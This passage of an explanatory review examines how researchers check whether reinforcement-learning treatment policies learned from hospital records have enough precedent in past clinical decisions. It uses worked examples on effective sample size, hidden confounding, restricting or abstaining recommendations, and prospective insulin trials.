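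The other explanation is extrapolation. This is unlikely at the level of whole states, because the test data alone contain 1,022 days on which clinicians gave the drug in these two states. It could still occur within a state, because each state is a cluster of patients who may differ in important ways. In one of the two, BNP averaged 540 with a standard deviation of 961, a wider spread than among all patients. In the other, it averaged 406, barely above the overall average of 397. If clinicians gave the drug mainly to patients with excess fluid, the records might contain few precedents for giving it to other patients in the same cluster.

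The size of the effect is another reason for caution. A fall from 3.8% to 2.2% would mean that a daily decision about one drug prevents about two in five deaths. With an ESS of 550, the lower figure is based on the equivalent of about 12 deaths. Testing on a later year guards against patterns that arose by chance in the training data, but not against confounding, because clinicians probably chose whom to treat in much the same way in 2019. The researchers acknowledge that some confounding may remain and call for prospective validation.

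### How a well-supported policy can do harm

Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but a doctor at the bedside can see that 400 of them have a lot of excess fluid. A diuretic helps these 400 and harms most of the others.

| | Patients | Received the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess fluid | 400 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 6 (6%) |
| Little excess fluid | 600 | 60 | 6 (10%) | 27 (5%) |

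Giving the drug to everyone would raise mortality from 4.5% to 6.8%, because 8 of the 400 patients with excess fluid and 60 of the 600 others would die. It seems to save lives because mortality is only 3.3% among the 360 patients who received the drug.

The estimate is wrong because doctors used information that the records lack, and none of the usual support checks would reveal the danger. Clinicians gave the drug to 36% of these patients, the ESS is 360 out of 1,000, and the average weight is exactly 1. Both hidden groups also include patients who received the drug and patients who didn't.

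Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, describe such hidden information as the realistic default for observational data. Their method calculates a range of possible values for a policy. The analyst chooses $\Lambda$, the largest factor by which hidden information could have multiplied or divided the odds of treatment, and the method finds the best and worst values consistent with that limit.

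In the example, 36% of patients receive the drug, so each of them normally has a weight of $1/0.36 \approx 2.8$. With $\Lambda = 2$, each weight can range from 1.9 to 4.6, as long as the average stays at 2.8. Giving the 12 patients who died the lowest or highest weight puts mortality under the policy between 2.3% and 5.5%. Since this range includes the current mortality of 4.5%, the analyst could no longer claim that the policy saves lives. Any $\Lambda$ above about 1.55 would cast doubt on the benefit.

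The range still misses the true figure of 6.8%, because what the doctors saw changed the odds of treatment by a factor of about five. The data can't show which $\Lambda$ is right, but Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest that experts could judge it by comparing it with how much the recorded variables influence treatment. Their method also assumes that hidden factors don't carry over from one decision to the next, which rules out lasting traits such as frailty.

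Keeping a policy close to the records doesn't solve this problem. Zhao notes that algorithms such as CQL and IQL reduce extrapolation but can't recover a causal effect that the data don't identify. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* limited its policy to treatment intensities that clinicians had used, but it still warns that patients treated as the policy recommends may simply have had better care in general.

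### Records that misrepresent past decisions

A recommendation can also appear well supported because researchers altered the data before training. Hospital staff take measurements and change treatments at irregular times, but researchers often group the records into fixed intervals. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used data resampled this way.

One study of intensive-care records examined cases in which staff adjusted a patient's insulin after an abnormal glucose reading. Grouping the data into time intervals put more than 70% of these pairs of readings and adjustments in the wrong order. When both fall in the same interval, the adjustment appears to be a response to earlier glucose levels, and the reading that prompted it appears to be its result. A policy may then appear to have many precedents for raising insulin at normal glucose levels, when staff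 were responding to high ones.

Frost and colleagues tested the consequences with 30 simulated diabetes patients. Policies trained on four-hour intervals with two of the cautious algorithms, IQL and CQL, did worse in the simulator than the policy that had produced the data. Fitted Q-evaluation on the grouped data didn't reveal this. For policies trained on two- or four-hour intervals, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as they achieved. With the original timings, both algorithms produced policies that did better than the one that had produced the data, and the predictions were fairly accurate. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, because it spaced decisions at random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse.

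### How often health studies report checks

Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, reviewed 79 intensive-care studies of treatments that change over time, 31 of which used reinforcement learning. Fifty-four studies (68%) did not mention overlap, five mentioned it without checking it, and 20 (25%) reported a check, which usually meant looking at the distribution of the weights.

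The reinforcement learning studies mentioned causal assumptions less often than the others, and it may be that none of them checked overlap. The review reports that 20 of the 42 studies using inverse-probability weighting, a standard statistical method, examined their weights, and these appear to be the same 20 studies that checked overlap.

Smit and colleagues also recorded how the 26 reinforcement learning studies with real patient data evaluated their policies. Fourteen used importance sampling, a fitted model or a doubly robust method. Thirteen plotted outcomes against the gap between recommended and actual doses, and nine of these reported no other evaluation. Even a random policy can look good in this kind of plot. Two studies reported no evaluation.

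Other reviews contain less about these checks. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) covers 246 papers on reinforcement learning in healthcare but doesn't formally assess their quality, because the field has no established reporting standards. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) records the algorithms, medical specialties, outcomes and results of 46 studies, but its list of extracted items doesn't include overlap. No review appears to have counted how many health studies report an ESS or compare recommended actions with recorded ones.

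Many studies may omit such checks because their policies were never meant for patients. *A scoping review of studies using observational data* (Mahar, McGuinness and colleagues, 2021) found that 45 of 63 studies of treatment rules mainly developed statistical methods and used real data only to demonstrate them.

Some studies report more. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of a sedative in critically ill patients, used both fitted Q-evaluation and weighted importance sampling and reported the ESS. For the weighting, it gave the recommended dose a probability of 0.99 and divided the remaining 0.01 among the other doses. This gives every patient a non-zero weight, so a mismatch would no longer show up in a count of patients with non-zero weights. It would still show up in the ESS, because patients whose doses differed from the recommendations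 usually get very small weights.

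## What follows a check: restricting, abstaining and testing in practice

When a check finds that some recommendations lack support in the past data, the team can still keep the rest of the policy. It can limit the policy to actions that clinicians have already used, leave the affected patients to usual care, withhold the unsupported recommendations and tell the clinician why, or collect data on the untried actions.

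### Limiting the policy to observed actions

One way to limit a policy is to set a minimum $\tau$, such as 5%, for the estimated probability that clinicians would choose an action in the patient's state. The limit should apply during training as well as to the finished recommendations. The training target from earlier then becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, \hat\beta(a' \mid s') \,\ge\, \tau} Q(s', a').$$

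If the analyst removes unsupported actions only after training, the inflated value estimates for those actions have already affected the estimates for earlier decisions. The policy may then steer patients towards a state because of the high estimated value of a treatment that it can no longer recommend there.

A minimum probability can exclude a treatment with many precedents and allow one with few. For example, a 5% minimum excludes a treatment that 300 of 10,000 similar patients in the records received (3%), but allows one that 3 of 50 received (6%). A team may therefore prefer to require a minimum number of precedents.

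The main drawback of any such limit is that the policy can't discover a treatment nobody has tried. In the hospital where half the doctors give 2 units of a drug and half give 8, the best dose might be 5, but a policy limited to recorded doses would never recommend it.

A limit can also be too loose. In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, the policy chooses between reduced, standard and intensified herbal treatment at each visit. To reduce extrapolation, the researchers allowed only these three tiers, all of which clinicians had used. But like the limit in the ventilator study, this one is marginal, meaning that it reflects use across all patients. It doesn't establish that clinicians used each tier in patients with similar levels of inflammation.

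The policy's recommendations depend strongly on calprotectin, a marker of bowel inflammation. It recommends intensified treatment 98.6% of the time in the tenth of patients with the highest levels, compared with 42.7% in the tenth with the lowest. The researchers don't report how often clinicians chose each tier at those levels, but others could calculate this from the visit-level data they have published.

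Clinicians' choices matched the policy at 1,165 of 4,068 visits, or 29%. Choosing among the three tiers at random would have matched about a third of the time. The policy therefore differs greatly from past practice, even though every tier it recommends appears in the records. The researchers acknowledge that some distributional mismatch may remain and describe the policy as a source of hypotheses for prospective studies.

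Zhao advises against relying on a large negative reward to prevent clearly dangerous actions, because the learned policy can still take them if rewards elsewhere outweigh the penalty. A hard limit on the action prevents this regardless of the reward.

### Usual care and abstention

A policy can also leave some decisions to clinicians, as the loop-diuretic policy does in most of its states. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* presents a method designed partly to minimise disruption to clinical work. However, any shortcomings of usual care remain in the states left to clinicians.

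Falling back on usual care also changes the policy that needs evaluating. If the system will fall back at half of the later decisions, the analyst has to repeat fitted Q-evaluation with usual care as the policy in those states.

Abstention goes further, because the clinician sees that the system has no recommendation. In *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, Li, Li and Li (2026) review research on pumps and other devices that support a failing heart. They argue that a policy should abstain rather than recommend an action that nobody has observed in similar patients. They say this advice comes from general methodology and that nobody has tested it in their field. They found no case of anyone running a learned policy for these devices prospectively, even without showing its output to clinicians.

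Zhao argues that a policy that abstains when it should can be worth more than one that always acts. Suppose a policy's recommendations have good support for 40% of patients and lower their complication rate by 5 percentage points. For the other 60%, the recommendations lack support and raise the rate by 4 points. Acting on all of them changes the overall rate by

$$-0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 4 = +0.4 \text{ points},$$

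which is slightly worse than usual care. Abstaining for the 60% lowers it by 2 points. In practice the team wouldn't know about the harm in advance, so it would have to rely on the lack of support as a warning.

A system that abstains gives the least help with unusual patients, for whom clinicians may want it most. Groups with few past records will also receive fewer recommendations, so the team should report how often the system abstains in each group. If it abstains often, clinicians may stop reading its messages.

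A bare "no recommendation" isn't much use. *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, a review of steroid treatment for life-threatening infections, suggests that advice to defer a decision should have a time limit, and that advice to reassess should prompt specific checks, such as whether the source of infection is under control and whether the patient has enough fluid. A system that abstains could similarly give its reason, for example that only two of 100 similar patients received the dose in question, and state when it will next review the case.

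### Collecting the missing data

When the risk is low, a team can run an experiment to fill gaps in the records. Mobile-health researchers use *micro-randomised trials*, which randomise each participant again at every decision, such as whether to send a walking suggestion that afternoon. The team sets the probability of each option, so it doesn't have to estimate the behaviour policy afterwards. Zhao recommends reporting these probabilities as part of the policy.

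The experiment exposes some people to an action that may be worse, and it can take a long time. If five patients a month enter a rare state and the team gives one in ten of them the untried treatment, collecting 30 cases takes five years.

More records of the same kind don't always help. Li and colleagues point out that the studies of learned policies for heart pumps include only patients who already have one. Adding more of these patients won't show what happens to eligible patients who don't receive a pump. To learn that, researchers need a group that starts with everyone who was eligible.

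### One recommendation from start to finish

In an invented case, a hospital's policy recommends 36 units of insulin a day for a patient who currently receives 24. The patient has impaired kidney function, which makes insulin act for longer and so increases the risk of low blood glucose.

1. The team has set its criterion in advance. It requires 30 similar patients who received a dose within 4 units of the recommended one. If none of 30 patients had a dangerous fall in glucose, the true rate would probably be below 10%.
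2. The team looks for similar patients. The records contain 200 with similar glucose, weight and current dose, and doctors ordered 32 to 40 units for 40 of them. The recommendation seems to pass.
3. The team checks which doses the patients actually received. Nurses gave the full dose to only 22 of the 40, because they hold back insulin when a patient isn't eating or has low glucose. The recommendation now fails.
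4. The team calculates the effective sample size. Half of the 200 patients have normal kidney function and had a 20% chance of receiving such a dose. The other half have impaired kidney function and had a 2% chance. The 22 patients therefore consist of 20 with a weight of 5 and two with a weight of 50, which gives

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{(20 \times 5 + 2 \times 50)^2}{20 \times 5^2 + 2 \times 50^2} = \frac{40{,}000}{5{,}500} \approx 7.$$

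5. The team decides whether to act, restrict or abstain. Only two of the precedents had impaired kidneys. Even if neither had low glucose, the true rate could be as high as 78%. The team withholds the recommendation of 36 units. If 35 patients with impaired kidneys received between 24 and 32 units, it could let the policy recommend 28 instead, after estimating the benefit of that dose.

The average weight across the 200 patients is exactly 1, so the team can't detect the problem from the average. The low effective sample size (ESS) leads them to the two patients who carry half of the total weight, and to the variable they left out when choosing similar patients.

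In step 3, comparing outcomes only among the 22 patients who received the full dose would make the dose look too safe. Nurses held back insulin from some patients because their glucose was low, so those 22 are the ones who tolerated it best. The team should also analyse all 40 patients by the dose the doctor ordered.

Most of these steps come from the literature. Zhao asks researchers to distinguish orders from delivered treatments, to report the ESS and the share of decisions outside reliable support, and to use uncertainty to decide whether a system recommends, restricts or defers. Li and colleagues also call for reporting the ESS next to any estimate of value, and for abstaining where similar patients never received the treatment. The advance criterion, the alternative dose and all the numbers are illustrations.

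The team should also use only information that doctors had when they placed the order. Li and colleagues distinguish when something happened, when staff could first see the result, and when someone entered it in the record. Small differences between these times can matter, because in the intensive-care records that Frost and colleagues examined, staff who raised insulin in response to high glucose did so a median of 14 minutes after the reading.

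### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a learned policy as a ladder with six rungs. Each rung depends on those below it but doesn't replace them.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem make clinical sense? | Clinicians and others review the states, actions and reward |
| Identification | Can past data support the comparison? | Checks of overlap, confounding, missing data and timing |
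| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with uncertainty |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Other rewards, subgroups and assumptions |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in real use? | Silent trials, micro-randomised trials, controlled introduction |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, re-evaluation and clear responsibility |

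Checks on support belong to the second rung, so passing one is an early result. Zhao wants researchers to state the highest rung each study has reached, so that nobody mistakes a good retrospective estimate for clinical validation.

Zhao also argues that the distance between a learned policy and past behaviour indicates how much of the proposed treatment is untested. That is a good reason to demand more prospective evidence for a policy that changes treatment a lot. But distance is a rough guide, because a policy can stay close to the records overall and still make a few entirely untested recommendations. The share of decisions outside reliable support should therefore also be reported.

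The ladder comes from a narrative review, and Zhao doesn't test whether projects that follow it produce better treatments. Still, the order makes sense, because the early steps cost less and put no patients at risk. In a silent trial, for instance, the system runs on current patients' data and stores its recommendations without showing them to anyone. The team can then check how many recommendations lack precedents and whether the data arrive in time. Because nobody follows the recommendations, the team can't see what states they would lead to.

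Simulators can explore those states only if they don't depend on the policy's own training data. Frost and colleagues' diabetes simulator met this condition. By contrast, Li and colleagues describe a study of 379 heart-pump patients that evaluated its policy in a simulator fitted to the policy's own training records. Such a simulator also has to extrapolate where the policy departs from past practice.

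### Prospective studies so far

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed of the three prospective human studies in Frost and colleagues' review. Wang, Liu and colleagues developed an insulin policy from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. Their algorithm learned by trial and error in a patient model fitted to the records. It also learned to imitate clinicians, which was meant to keep the doses within a reasonable range.

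Before using the policy on patients, Wang and colleagues compared its doses with those clinicians had given the same patients. The average difference was 1.10 units in one test set and 1.20 in another. They presented this as a measure of accuracy, but it is also a conditional comparison of recommended with recorded actions. The average could still hide a few large differences. They also plotted glucose control against the gap between recommended and actual doses, but this kind of plot can make even a random policy look good.

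Two small prospective studies followed. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger randomised trial that involved several of the same researchers.

| | Wang and colleagues, bedside study | Wang and colleagues, trial | Ying and colleagues, trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 20 | 16 | 149 |
| Comparison group | None | None | Doses set by senior physicians |
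| Recommendations adopted | 77.5% at the second review | 90.2% | 98.9% |
| Main result | Physicians' ratings stayed stable or improved | Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L in five days | 76.4% of time in the target range, against 73.6% |

The fall in glucose in the 16-patient trial is weak evidence, because glucose would probably fall anyway in hospital patients whose doctors adjust their insulin every day. The randomised trial addresses this problem by comparing the system with senior physicians. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 percentage points less time in the target range with the system to 8.0 points more, or from 39 minutes a day less to 115 minutes more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 6 points, so they concluded that the system was no worse than the physicians.

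However, Ying and colleagues don't describe their system as reinforcement learning. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, calls it machine learning-driven. The trial is therefore only indirect evidence about learned policies. The article also describes no check for distributional mismatch before the trial, though it reports that the system had matched senior physicians in past data.

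The other two studies that Frost and colleagues found concern different treatments. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) tests a policy that adjusts electrical stimulation of the brain. Clinical protocols required the researchers to estimate the policy's performance from past data before using it. In patients, it controlled symptoms as well as constant stimulation did and used significantly less energy, and the estimates had ranked the candidate policies well. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of personalised rehabilitation after prostate surgery.

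The insulin systems seem to have stayed close to usual practice. Wang and colleagues' doses differed little from clinicians' doses on average. In the randomised trial, the two groups' daily doses didn't differ significantly once the researchers allowed for different starting doses. Zhao's argument implies that relatively little of these treatments was untested. The insulin results are weak evidence about policies that depart much further from usual practice, such as the one for ulcerative colitis or the one that recommends thousands of extra steps a day.

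### What only a trial can show

Randomisation in a trial balances the groups on average, even for factors nobody recorded, which no support check on past data can do. A trial also shows what happens when clinicians can reject a recommendation, because treatment then depends on both the system and its users.

In the 16-patient trial, physicians rejected about one recommendation in ten. If those were the most dangerous ones, the good safety record depended on the physicians' judgement, so the system might do worse alone. In Ying and colleagues' study, physicians rejected only eight of 760 recommendations, so the result is closer to what the system would achieve alone. But the high adoption rate doesn't prove that the recommendations were good, since people sometimes trust automated advice too readily. Zhao asks researchers to specify when clinicians may override a system and how they will analyse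 the overrides.

A trial also records the states people reach by following the policy, so the team can repeat its support check on them. Five days is enough to see how glucose responds to a new dose, but people in the step-count programme would take years to reach many of its new states.

Trials can also miss problems. If the system makes a certain kind of recommendation once in 1,000 decisions, there is a 47% chance that it never appears in 760 decisions. None of the 75 patients in the AI group had severe low glucose, but that result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. Ying and colleagues also excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, so the trial didn't test how the system would treat them. A retrospective check can find rare or poorly supported recommendations that a trial of this size could miss.

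### Approval and monitoring

Li and colleagues mention guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on the credibility of computer models in applications for medical devices. They read it to mean that the regulator will want to know a model's specific use and the evidence that it is credible for that use. This isn't a rule about training data, but it affects which data can help justify a policy. Records of patients who already have a heart pump might help justify a policy for adjusting the pump, but they can't justify using the same policy to decide who should get a pump.

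After launch, patients, staffing and treatment standards change. Zhao recommends monitoring the recommended actions, outcomes in different groups, uncertainty, overrides and data quality. A substantial change should lead to a review, a return to the earlier practice or a new prospective study. Even small counts can be informative. If clinicians normally override about 1% of recommendations, five or more overrides in a batch of 100 would occur by chance in fewer than one batch in 200.

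The system also changes the records the team checks it against. If clinicians adopt nearly every recommendation, a new check will find plenty of precedents for whatever the system recommends. Their outcomes are worth studying, but few similar patients will have received a different treatment for comparison. The team should therefore keep the records from before the launch separate and note which later decisions followed a recommendation.
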